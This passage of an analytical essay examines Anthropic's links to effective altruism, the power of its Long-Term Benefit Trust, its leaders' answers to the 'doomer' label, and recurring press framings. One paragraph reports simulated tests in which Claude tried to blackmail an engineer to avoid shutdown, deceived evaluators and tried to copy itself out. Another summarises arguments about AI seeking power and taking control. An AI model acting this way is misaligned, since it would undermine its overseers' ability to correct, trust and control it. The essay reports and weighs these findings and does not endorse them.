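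By October 21, 2026, when *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the members, Shah was the only one of the five left. The other current members were Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it cited his years in the State Department, in Congress and at the National Security Council. The fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee was able to go straight to a senior job at the company he had been overseeing, which is a better reason to doubt the Trust's independence than anything in the table.

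The Trust also gained power as the movement's presence on it shrank. When Robinson and Bahl left, Anthropic (2026) credited the trustees with appointing directors such as Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell joined the board a few weeks later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) described him as a former finance chief of both companies and a top official in the first Trump administration. Anthropic announced that the Trust had also appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By early October, according to loops, the Trust elected four of the seven directors. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan held three of those seats, and the fourth was vacant.

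Nothing in these directors' careers suggests that they quietly shared the outlook of the early trustees who chose them. At least one critic of Anthropic has instead complained that he could find little sign that Hastings cares about existential risk.

### How much power the Trust has

Even if every member of the Trust were an effective altruist, they would control Anthropic only if the Trust did. Its formal powers are strong. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that an opaque trust chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions.

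Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes a special share that would give the seven co-founders power rivaling the Trust's. The company would issue this single share to an entity belonging to the founders just before the listing. It would carry 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Trust's own stock has no vote on those matters. The founders could therefore win an ordinary stockholder vote even if every other investor opposed them, while the Trust would keep its majority of the board.

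If the trustees and founders disagreed about whether to release a dangerous model, the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three when every seat was filled. But one of the Trust's seats was vacant in early October, so the vote could have split three to three. Under the rules that loops described before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would then have broken the tie.

The founders may also be able to get around the Trust. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Lawyers who worked on the design explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the required supermajority grows over time because the commitment should become harder to undo as the technology becomes more powerful. In October 2026 loops could not find this override in the company's certificate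 of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees weak in practice, even if nobody intended that.

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, went through the filing two days after it appeared and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the Trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He also thought the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

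### What the ties can and cannot show

Some of Anthropic's staff are certainly effective altruists, but it is harder to say how much this influences the company. One employee, who identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do, called Anthropic vastly more "EA-flavored" than almost any other large company, but vastly less so than the movement's own organizations. This is one insider's opinion, though it fits the conference figures well. It also explains why two honest people can give opposite answers, since the pledges and talk of existential risk will stand out to someone who comes from a bank, and the sales team to someone who comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

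There is also good evidence that people who belonged to the movement helped fund and staff Anthropic, though no central body decided this. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried's circle invested early, and Karnofsky and Carlsmith had both worked at Open Philanthropy before they joined. An early investment shows that the investor liked the plan or expected to make money, and it gives the investor whatever rights come with the shares, but it doesn't show that the company kept doing what the investor wanted.

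By one critic's account, Moskovitz and Singh both came away from talking with Dario Amodei with the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own description did push the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a rough strategy and never an explicit commitment. Whether the investors misunderstood or the company changed course, two of its best-known effective altruist backers did not get what they thought they had been told to expect.

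The later hires matter most to the question of whether the movement's ideas shape the company's decisions. Karnofsky and Carlsmith took jobs writing its safety rules and Claude's principles, so their beliefs can end up in the product. Karnofsky's marriage is much weaker evidence, and if he had never worked at Anthropic, it would reveal very little about how the company makes decisions. The marriage raises fair questions about hiring, particularly since Mathews and Goldman counted three close family members in influential roles, but it can't show that his wife shares his philosophy.

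A reporter could not have predicted what the new Responsible Scaling Policy would require even from knowing that Karnofsky, an effective altruist, was writing it. When he explained the policy, he argued for approaches that help companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. Transformer reported that critics consider his argument motivated reasoning.

The movement's ideas are also hard to separate from those of AI safety in general. Anthropic was training Claude on a written constitution at least two years before Carlsmith arrived, and people can fear powerful AI without having read any moral philosophy. Stronger evidence of the movement's influence would be a decision that merely cautious people would be unlikely to make. The best candidate may be Anthropic's hiring of someone to lead work on "model welfare," which asks whether AI systems might have interests that deserve moral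 concern. Few people outside the movement's circles were discussing this, and Anthropic seems to have taken it more seriously than its competitors did. The movement's ideas therefore probably have some influence, but no one has measured how much.

The claim that effective altruism controls Anthropic is much weaker. The best argument for it is that the founders hold the votes, and several of them have signed the pledge or called themselves effective altruists. But this shows only that people influenced by the movement control the company. They don't take orders from the movement, which has no central authority. The Centre for Effective Altruism can't dismiss Dario Amodei, and the Centre's chief executive gave up his place on the Trust.

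OpenAI's history supports the same conclusion. Karnofsky sat on its board from 2017 to 2021. By the standard some people apply to Anthropic, that made OpenAI an effective altruist company for years. Yet when directors with ties to the movement fired Sam Altman, they could not keep him from returning.

Much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic is also associated with effective altruism, as the employee who described the company's "flavor" pointed out. One long critique, written for effective altruists, accused the leadership of abandoning safety commitments, lobbying to weaken AI laws and putting secret non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. Its author urged Anthropic's employees to demand answers from the board, which would be unnecessary if these critics could instruct the company themselves.

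Some critics think Anthropic influences effective altruism, rather than the reverse. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt advanced AI development, accused the grantmaker Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Her accusation doesn't establish that motive, since grantmakers can have many reasons for turning down an applicant. But Anthropic's staff are about to become some of the richest donors in the movement's history, which makes her worry at least as plausible as the idea that effective altruists secretly run the company.

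## How have Anthropic's leaders answered the two labels?

Dario and Daniela Amodei have both said that they are not effective altruists, and Dario has also written at length against doomerism. These answer different charges, since effective altruism is a matter of someone's values and associations, and doomerism is a matter of what they expect to happen. Ben Mann, for example, was an effective altruist but not a doomer, and many people who are frightened of AI have never heard of effective altruism. A pledge signed years ago can embarrass an executive who plays down the movement, but it is weak evidence of how likely that executive thinks a catastrophe is.

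### Sympathy, distance and overlap

In 2023 both Amodeis rejected the effective altruist label but expressed sympathy for some of the movement's ideas. FTX had collapsed less than a year before, so they had an obvious reason to keep their distance. Their answer was still sensible, because people can agree with part of a philosophy without joining the movement that promotes it.

The answers became more distant in March 2025, when Steven Levy profiled Anthropic for the technology magazine Wired. Daniela Amodei told him that she was "not the expert on effective altruism," that she didn't identify with the terminology, and that she had the impression it was "a bit of an outdated term." Right after her answer, Levy raised the obvious objection that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had made his career in the movement. Amanda Askell said she had definitely met effective altruists at the company, but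 that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything."

Later that year Dario Amodei discussed Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most notorious member, with the tech publication Big Technology. He said Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit as an investor because he was optimistic about AI and interested in safety, but had raised enough red flags that Anthropic kept him off the board and gave him non-voting shares. Amodei gave this account after Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction, but the non-voting shares were a term of the original deal, which is harder to invent afterward than a feeling of unease.

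Daniela Amodei gave a third answer in *The Most Disruptive Company in the World*, a profile by Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo that TIME (2026) published online on March 11. She compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology" in some ways but have no political affiliation. The same day, Effective Altruism Forum user anormative called this a notable change from what she had told Wired. Another user replied that her position was the same and only the public relations had improved. A third suspected that the company had to drop the Wired answer because people had laughed at it so much.

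The TIME answer is less of a change from the 2023 one, since sympathy without membership is nearly the same as overlap without affiliation. The 2025 answer, at least as Wired quoted it, is the exception because it contains no acknowledgment of sympathy.

### Were the 2025 answers candid?

In a March 30, 2025 forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, the pseudonymous user burner2 (2025) accused the company of hiding ties to effective altruism that anyone could check. The title echoes the words OpenAI's board used when it fired Sam Altman. burner2 did not mind if the Amodeis no longer considered themselves effective altruists, and objected only to the suggestion that Anthropic had no strong ties to the movement. Most of the evidence was the pledges, early investors and trustees that reporters had already named. burner2 also cited Anthropic's first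 company value, to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run."

burner2 suggested that a better reply would have been "yes, many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles." The evasiveness about such a small matter made burner2 less confident that the company would be honest when the stakes were higher.

Some commenters thought it reasonable for people to limit the groups they publicly identify with, especially when speaking to a journalist who may be planning a hostile story. The Anthropic employee who called the company "EA-flavored" also sympathized, because a reporter looking for someone's most damning statement will usually find something. But the employee thought the quotations gave "a pretty misleading picture" on their own, and would not have made those statements.

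Another defender pointed out that the two quotations came to only 44 words, in an article that itself described Anthropic's links to the movement. That context helped Wired's readers, but it came from Levy rather than the people he quoted. Nobody on the forum knew what Levy had asked. A denial would have been more natural if he had asked whether Anthropic was an effective altruist company than if he had asked about its history. The post's title also implies a pattern of evasion, but its examples of evasion came from a single article.

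The best defense of Anthropic's leaders is that people can leave a movement. Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge more than ten years before the Wired profile, and according to one commenter, the person who signed three places after him no longer considers himself an effective altruist. A commenter on another forum thread, *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, had lost any affinity with the movement because it had gone "from tuberculosis to transhumanism." But this commenter doubted that Anthropic's staff could have the same reason, since Anthropic predicts that AI as capable as people will arrive very soon. Leaving also doesn't explain why someone would avoid mentioning that they once belonged. One critic argued that honesty requires at least acknowledging the past, and ideally explaining what changed.

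Daniela Amodei's remark that she was not the expert on effective altruism was misleading without quite being false. It is hard to refute as worded, because marrying an expert doesn't make someone an expert. But it suggests that she knew little about the subject, and a commenter found that the couple's 2017 wedding website said "We are both excited about effective altruism" and explained the term. Other commenters considered it unfair to quote a wedding website. It would be unfair to most people, but she was the president of a frontier lab, talking to the press about the same subject.

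Nothing in the record contradicts her statement that she didn't identify with the terminology. The statement describes her view in 2025, and she could have been excited about the movement eight years earlier and changed her mind since.

The weakest claim is Daniela Amodei's that "effective altruism" is an "outdated" term. She called this only an impression, and one commenter guessed that she might have meant that the movement she once knew was gone. But if she meant that people no longer used the term, she was wrong, because in March 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism still had that name, and its chief executive sat on Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust.

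Askell's answer was evasive. She said she had "met" effective altruists at work, which made the movement sound further from her than it was, since she had signed the pledge herself and still mentioned it on her website. The word "theme" made her claim too vague to disprove, and she denied only that the organization was about effective altruism, not that she had been an effective altruist.

The 2026 comparison with politics fits the record much better, at least for Daniela Amodei. It fits her brother Dario less well, because he signed the pledge, which is about the closest thing effective altruism has to formal membership.

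One commenter on this distancing was surprised that anyone expected more from executives of a company then worth $61.5 billion, since nearly all big companies talk this way. Another argued that evasive answers are bad tactics because they imply the association is shameful, which helps people who want to use it against the company. That seems right, since the ties were public. Denying their importance could hide very little, and it gave critics a second thing to complain about.

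### Amodei's case against doomerism

Big Technology reported that some people in Silicon Valley saw Dario Amodei as a doomer who wanted to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out competitors. Amodei said "I get really angry" when people call him a doomer, and explained that his father died of a rare illness in 2006. Within four years, a breakthrough turned the illness from 50 percent fatal to 95 percent curable. Amodei believes that faster science saves lives, and said he warns about AI's risks "so that we don't have to slow down."

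This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he is indifferent to AI's benefits. It does not show that he is optimistic about the risks, since someone whose father died because scientific progress was too slow could also be terrified of AI.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he wanted a "race to the top," in which other companies would copy Anthropic's safety practices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar accusation from super PACs, political groups that can raise unlimited money. These super PACs, whose backers included Meta and OpenAI, said the "doomers" of the AI safety community were promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. Anthropic says all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

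Anthropic's conduct mostly supports Amodei's claim that he doesn't want to slow the whole field. The company has held back individual products. TIME reported that it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days in 2025, after a trial suggested the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, summarized a June 2026 interview in which Amodei explained why Anthropic had not released Mythos, a model that could carry out an entire cyberattack on its own. He said that defenses were not yet good enough and that waiting had cost the company money.

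In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan told TIME that such one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders think both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A chief executive who mainly wanted to slow AI down would probably not have given up the old promise.

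Amodei's fullest answer is his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines doomerism partly as the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly as thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way." He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash certain and made it harder for people like him to warn about AI's risks. Politicians then turned to AI's opportunities, just as the real danger was getting closer.

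He rejects an argument for inevitability that goes roughly like this. Developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with almost all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general. Once it is capable enough, it takes control from people and, as a side effect, probably destroys them or leaves them powerless.

Amodei replies that this is a vague conceptual argument that people have mistaken for a proof. In his experience, neat stories about how AI systems will behave often turn out to be wrong. He also objects to the argument's hidden assumption that a model must single-mindedly pursue one goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are more complicated. A model absorbs many humanlike motivations and characters, or "personas," from the human writing it first learns from. Later training seems mostly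 to select among these personas rather than give the model a new goal.

Amodei still thinks AI could be dangerous, because a model with a strange personality can do harm without any master plan. It might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or come to believe it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. He accepts a "more moderate" pessimism, in which some odd behaviors will be persistent and destructive, and will matter more as models become more capable. He denies only that it is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles," that AI will turn against its makers' intentions.

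This is a good argument against certainty that AI will destroy humanity, but the essay gives little reason to put the chance at 20 percent rather than 60 percent. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira discussed the essay with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and titled one segment "The 'Inevitability' Strawman." The complaint seems largely fair. Most people would use the word "doomer" for someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not and wants AI development stopped, even if that person doesn't believe doom is inevitable.

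The broader part of the definition, about quasi-religious thinking, is hard to apply because it concerns how people reason and talk. The Information profiled Amodei in the summer of 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation, *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). In it, an Anthropic investor describes Amodei himself as more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

According to the same translation, Amodei once put the chance of AI going very badly at 25 percent. In the June interview, according to 虎嗅网, he put the chance that AI would cause civilization to collapse at 10 to 25 percent. In his essay, he writes that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. These statements are compatible, since even a 25 percent risk leaves odds of three to one in humanity's favor. But the middle of his range is about 17 percent, roughly the risk in a round of Russian roulette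 with one bullet in six chambers.

Whether Amodei is a doomer therefore depends on what the word means. He isn't a fatalist and doesn't want AI development to stop. But if a doomer is just someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe, it is hard to deny that he is one, given his own estimates of the risk.

Amodei also hasn't tried very hard to sound cheerful. The Information reported that early in 2026, an Anthropic director suggested an image campaign about AI's promise in fields such as drug discovery. Amodei immediately refused, saying that companies used to do this but the questions were more existential this time. During that summer's World Cup, Anthropic ran a television ad that opened with bleak images, including a row of tombstones. TIME's Harry Booth wrote in July that the company's advertising had struck many people as tone-deaf but was more candid than most AI marketing.

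The 2025 answers about effective altruism made Anthropic sound more ordinary than it was, whereas Amodei kept talking about the danger of AI even when it hurt the company's image. His essay did not get rid of the "doomer" label. Eight months after he published it, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that allies of the president were casting him as the face of AI "doomerism."

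## Which ways of telling the story recur in later profiles, and are they fair?

Five framings recur in profiles of Anthropic from 2025 and 2026. They portray Anthropic as a company whose staff live with dread, a company building the very thing it fears, the industry's conscience, a closed and secretive community, or a place where philosophers raise a machine. Each framing depends on a choice of facts and scenes, which shapes what readers think the story is about. It can mislead by omission even if every detail is true.

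Most writers mix several framings, and they disagree about how much effective altruism matters. The table compares the two features from 2023 with two later pieces about the company as a whole: Big Technology's profile of Dario Amodei, published in the summer of 2025, and Eric Levitz's Vox essay *The AI industry's civil war* (2026).

| Piece | Main framings | Is effective altruism named? |
|---|---|---|
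| Roose, New York Times, 2023 | Dread; building what it fears | Yes, at length |
| Matthews, Vox, 2023 | Building what it fears | Yes, at length |
| Big Technology, 2025 | Building what it fears; a close-knit founding group | Once, in a sentence about early investors |
| Levitz, Vox, 2026 | The industry's conscience; building what it fears | Yes, as the root of the company's outlook |

### What changed after 2023

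The most obvious change is in Anthropic's finances. Matthews had visited a company with a few hundred thousand users that needed to raise billions. Two years later, its annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. Big Technology also reported that the company was heading for a loss of about $3 billion that year. Its reporter heard from a start-up founder who could not rely on Claude because it was down too often, and from a developer who had got $6,000 worth of use in a month from a $200 subscription.

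The most anxious scene in that profile is about an investment, not the end of the world. In January 2025, the venture capitalist Ravi Mhatre was about to lead a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model at a fortieth of its competitors' prices. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent the following Monday. Mhatre's firm wired Anthropic $1 billion the same day, which he described as "extraordinarily stressful." The profile mentions effective altruism in only one sentence, about investors who backed Anthropic early, "when the movement and company were close."

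Later profiles also give more space to politics. In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a feature for The Verge, Field (2025) noted that Anthropic was the only AI company to speak out against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. When this angered the White House, Amodei published a statement stressing where the company agreed with the administration. In March 2026, Levitz described a contest between political groups, in which Anthropic had given $20 million to one that supports regulation, while investors in OpenAI and others had put $100 million into one that wants to override state laws.

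The third change is the interest in Claude's character. In 2023 coverage, Claude was mainly something the staff worried about. Later pieces describe its personality, which people at Anthropic shape and customers like.

### Staff who live with dread

Roose's sleepless employee has no close equivalent in the later pieces. Field spent time with Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies how people use Claude and how it affects them, and wrote that its members clearly felt "an enormous responsibility" for showing the public what the technology would do. But when she asked what they struggled with, most of them mentioned a lack of time and resources. One researcher, Alex Tamkin, wondered how he was supposed to talk to 12 people, fix 20 errors and still get enough sleep before a report came out.

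The rest of her account is fairly cheerful. The team has long breakfasts in the cafeteria, works out together and takes day trips to the beach. Its members talk about the "cone of uncertainty" when they aren't sure what their data mean, and they keep a traffic cone with googly eyes in the office as a mascot. The headline, about people trying to keep AI from "destroying everything," doesn't fit this description well. Most of the work Field describes concerns jobs, elections, bias and emotional dependence on chatbots, which are serious subjects but not threats to humanity's survival. As with Roose's feature two years before, someone who read only the headline would have expected a more frightened team.

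But the team Field visited may be calmer than the rest of the company. It measures what is already happening, whereas the people who study whether future models might escape control have more reason to think about extinction. Public relations staff also stayed with Field throughout her visit, and few employees would admit to despair in front of them. The open statements by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in September 2026 show that at least some people were very frightened.

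Later profiles suggest that fear and ordinary office life coexist at Anthropic. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and helps lead its alignment science team, told Big Technology there might be "a period of rapid capability progress" in which people could lose control of a system that keeps improving itself. He described this as an engineering problem his team was working on. He could come across as terrified or calm, depending on whether a writer reports the content of that remark or its tone.

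### A company building what it fears

This framing has survived best because new events keep fitting it. At Anthropic's first developer conference, in May 2025, Amodei introduced Claude 4 and repeatedly told the audience that new models would come faster. Part of the reason was that Anthropic's engineers were using its own coding tools to build the next models. Big Technology asked Jared Kaplan whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Kaplan thought it might be two or three years away, or much longer. "Maybe people like me won't really have much to do," he said.

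The same profile reports that in Anthropic's own simulated tests, Claude repeatedly tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, worked to deceive evaluators who might rewrite its values, and attempted to copy itself out of the company's systems. When asked whether his hopes for AI might blind him to the danger, Amodei replied that Anthropic had become better at controlling its models with every release, and that such failures appear only when researchers test the models very hard. His reply is consistent with these results, but the last point is reassuring only if the tests cover the situations that will matter later, and nobody can be sure that they do.

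Amodei's biography suggests that he wanted AI for biology research before he was afraid of it. That order makes his choice to build it look much less strange than it does when the story is told as a paradox, which assumes that the fear came first and he decided to build AI anyway. As a graduate student at Princeton, he moved from physics to biology after his father's death and studied the retina, because it offered a chance to see what every cell in a network was doing. He was so unhappy with the available instruments that he helped invent a better sensor. He then studied proteins in and around tumors at Stanford and came to feel that the problems of biology were "beyond human scale." Understanding them would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and AI looked like the only way to get them. He became interested in AI safety later, while working at Google.

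Anthropic's business raises a more serious problem than the supposed paradox, because it gives the company a strong commercial reason to stay at the frontier, independent of any concern about safety. In 2025, most of its revenue came from companies that built Claude into their products. ChatGPT's users come back partly out of habit, but a company that uses Claude can replace it with a better model. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box and an Anthropic customer, said there was a clear advantage in being six months or a year ahead, especially in coding.

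Levitz reported that the company thinks the two motives point the same way because safety researchers need cutting-edge models to study, as Amodei had told Roose in 2023. The argument is reasonable but very convenient, since by its logic almost anything that helps Anthropic compete also contributes to safety. Cases where the motives conflict are more useful evidence, and they are mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its old promise to pause, citing competition. But Fortune reported in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training. That counts equally in favor of both companies, though reporters seldom describe OpenAI as afraid of its own products.

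### The industry's conscience

Deep Ganguli, who leads the societal impacts team, told Field, "We are going to tell the truth." He sees his job as finding and publishing "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies have reasons not to publicize. Field found no direct equivalent of his team at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors. Most labs have people who try to prevent direct harms such as scams, but Ganguli's group has a much broader assignment.

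After Claude's launch in 2023, thousands and then millions of people were using it, and the team had little idea what for. Reading their conversations would have told the researchers a great deal but violated people's privacy. The team's best-known tool, Clio, instead sorts conversations into clusters by topic, such as developing web applications, interpreting dreams or preparing for disasters, so that staff can see the general pattern. Field compared it to Google Trends.

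Researchers Miles McCain and Tamkin then used Clio to check Anthropic's safety monitoring. They found people generating pornographic stories. They also found that the company's safety filters had missed a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. They published the results, and Anthropic improved its detection of coordinated misuse.

This is real openness about a real failure. It is also fairly easy, because a company that finds a spam network, fixes the problem and tells its competitors looks diligent. Ganguli said he had not once felt unsupported by the leadership in four years, and his colleagues said they had no tangible reason to worry. But none of the findings Field described would have lost Anthropic a large customer or delayed an important model. Until the team finds something that would, nobody can know how the executives will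 react.

The size of the team is another reason for doubt. It had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. Ganguli met Kaplan every month but did not talk to Amodei regularly. Amodei once messaged him to suggest a study of AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing one. Most of the team's members wanted Anthropic to use their research more in its products, so their work may have had little effect on what the company sells, even if they were honest and it listened to them.

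When Anthropic considered taking money from Gulf states that it had once seemed eager to avoid, Amodei wrote to employees that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule for running a business. Wired obtained the message, and Big Technology quoted it. The message counts against any portrayal of the company as unusually principled, though it was more honest than pretending that the investors had become virtuous.

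The framing also implies that other companies lack a conscience, which is unfair to many of the people who work there. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting those limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Levitz suspected that it acted more from opportunism than principle. The episode supports calling Anthropic's decision unusual, but since employees at its competitors backed the same limits, it doesn't show that Anthropic's employees are unusually decent.

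### A closed and secretive community

The best scene for this framing is Field's failed attempt to see where Ganguli's team works. Saffron Huang, a researcher on the team, apparently keeps a tungsten cube on her desk, but Field had to take her word for it because most of the headquarters was off-limits to visitors. Field asked to see the workspace, then for a photograph, then for a photograph with the screens blacked out, and got an apologetic no each time. She interviewed people in a conference room instead. She pointed out that researchers committed to telling the public the truth still need the company's approval for their work.

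Other details make the founders sound like a clan. Levitz described the home the Amodei siblings once shared with Holden Karnofsky as an effective altruist group house. At OpenAI, colleagues called the group around Dario Amodei "the pandas" because he loves the animals. Some people there thought he worried too much about keeping the technology's potential secret, and some saw his focus on safety as a way to take over the company. After the split, Anthropic's first 15 or 20 employees met for weekly lunches in a San Francisco park, each bringing a chair. Jack Clark told Big Technology that the strangest thing was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside."

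Most of this is typical of a small start-up. Friends often found companies together, and founders who did not expect to succeed would have trouble asking anyone for money. Anthropic also outgrew its early closeness. The company tried to stay below 150 employees until its chatbot took off in 2023. Later it sometimes hired more people in a day than it had employed in its first year. Eric Schmidt, who invested at the start, said Amodei had promised to run a very small company and had not kept the promise, adding that "now it's a normal company."

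The people Field met don't look like members of a sect, either. Esin Durmus was interested in computer science and linguistics. Kunal Handa had been studying how babies learn concepts, and got in by sending Tamkin an unsolicited email. Huang had founded a nonprofit to give the public a say in how AI is governed. Field's account of how they joined doesn't mention effective altruism. To recruit Handa and Huang, who were both considering graduate school, Ganguli told them they could do the research they wanted with help from engineers and designers.

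Anthropic also became more secretive as its community became less close. Roose spent weeks at the headquarters in 2023, but Field, who visited when the company was more than ten times as large, could not see a desk. By 2025 Anthropic had far more valuable information on its screens and a larger public relations department, which explains the change more simply than a wish to hide its beliefs. If it were hiding them, one would expect it to have been most guarded when believers were a larger share of the staff. The secrecy is still fair to criticize in a company that asks the public to trust it, but many large technology companies would have treated Field the same way.

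### Philosophers bringing up a machine

Philosophers do help decide how Claude behaves. Amanda Askell has worked on its character for years, and The Wall Street Journal profiled her for it in 2026. Joe Carlsmith joined her in late 2025. Upbringing also seems a natural comparison for a technical reason. As Levitz explained, engineers don't write a large language model line by line. They create the conditions in which it develops, by having it find patterns in vast amounts of text, and they can't fully read the result. Anthropic then tries to give the model a basic identity and values to guide it in situations nobody anticipated.

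The comparison to a philosopher talking with a child leaves out most of the people involved. In 2023, Huang's nonprofit and Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 randomly chosen Americans to deliberate and set rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared their answers with its own written principles and made some changes, according to Field. Durmus's first paper at the company examined whether chatbots like Claude give opinions that don't represent the range of views around the world. Leike's team uses reward systems in training to discourage deception and blackmail, which is closer to quality control than to a conversation.

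Politics and commerce shape Claude too. Anthropic published an account of its efforts to make the model more politically middle-of-the-road months after President Trump banned federal agencies from buying "woke AI." The ban may have been a reason, but a company that sells to people of all parties also has its own reasons to avoid taking sides. When Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in July 2023, reviewers loved its emotionally intelligent personality. Big Technology traced that personality to the company's safety work and credited the chatbot with persuading businesses to take notice.

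The framing does get the stakes right. Ganguli told Field that people were asking Claude for friendship, career coaching and advice on how to vote. A few people's choices about how it responds could therefore influence a very large number of private decisions. The team doesn't yet know how large that influence is, because Clio can show what people ask but not what they do afterward. McCain said this left the researchers "to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be." Readers might worry more that nobody can yet measure the results than about whether philosophers are the right people to raise Claude.

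### Do effective altruist ideas explain the company?

Levitz made the clearest argument that the movement matters, writing that effective altruism "heavily" informs Anthropic's outlook and that this outlook sets the company apart from its rivals. He placed AI companies on a spectrum between accelerationists, who want AI to improve as fast as possible with little government interference, and doomers, who think AI is all but certain to cause human extinction without radical restraints. He put Anthropic between the two and saw OpenAI, Meta and Google as leaning toward acceleration. Besides the foundation grant that Matthews had already disclosed, Vox disclosed a partnership agreement between its publisher and OpenAI.

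Levitz gave the accelerationists a serious argument, which is that caution also causes deaths. Tens of millions of people have cancer and some 700 million live in poverty. If advanced AI could help them, more of them will die with each year of delay, and those deaths are far less hypothetical than deaths from a future AI catastrophe. Accelerationists also think safety rules protect large companies, because small ones can't afford compliance teams and elaborate tests. Levitz noted that they rarely acknowledge how well their principles fit their financial interests.

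Amodei accepts a good deal of the first point, because his father died a few years before a treatment improved. He differs from the accelerationists mainly in taking low-probability, very large losses seriously, which is characteristic of effective altruism. This concern helps explain why Anthropic spends so much effort on biological weapons and loss of control, which have not yet killed anyone, and why it supported state laws aimed at such risks.

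Big Technology explained Amodei with almost no reference to effective altruism. It said his father's death made him want faster science, and his experiments made him expect very powerful AI. "He looked at this technology and assumed it would work," Clark said, and anyone who assumes that will be concerned about safety. There is evidence that his motives go back even further. As a student in March 2003, Amodei wrote in his college newspaper that most of his classmates opposed the coming invasion of Iraq but would not give "one millisecond of their time" to stopping it. Effective altruism did not exist yet, but his complaint that people don't act on their moral views would have fit well within it.

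The two explanations are compatible. Someone with that temperament was likely to find effective altruism appealing, and living with people like Karnofsky would have given him arguments and company. The movement also provides a reason to concentrate on extinction in particular, but it explains other things less well, such as opposition to mass surveillance. That is an old civil-liberties position, and more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI shared it without relying on a theory about expected value.

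Levitz himself doubted that these differences would last. If one lab refuses to provide a dangerous capability and another sells it, the refusal may achieve little, and companies under pressure tend to copy whatever works. He expected Anthropic to gradually become more like its rivals unless the government stepped in. Within five months, some of the rivals' senior people had moved toward Anthropic.

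### Is Anthropic unusually afraid?

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement warning that the world lacks the technical and political tools to deliberately slow frontier AI. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signers worried most about recursive self-improvement that outruns people's ability to understand or control it. Willison (2026) noted that intense competition between the companies was also part of the concern.

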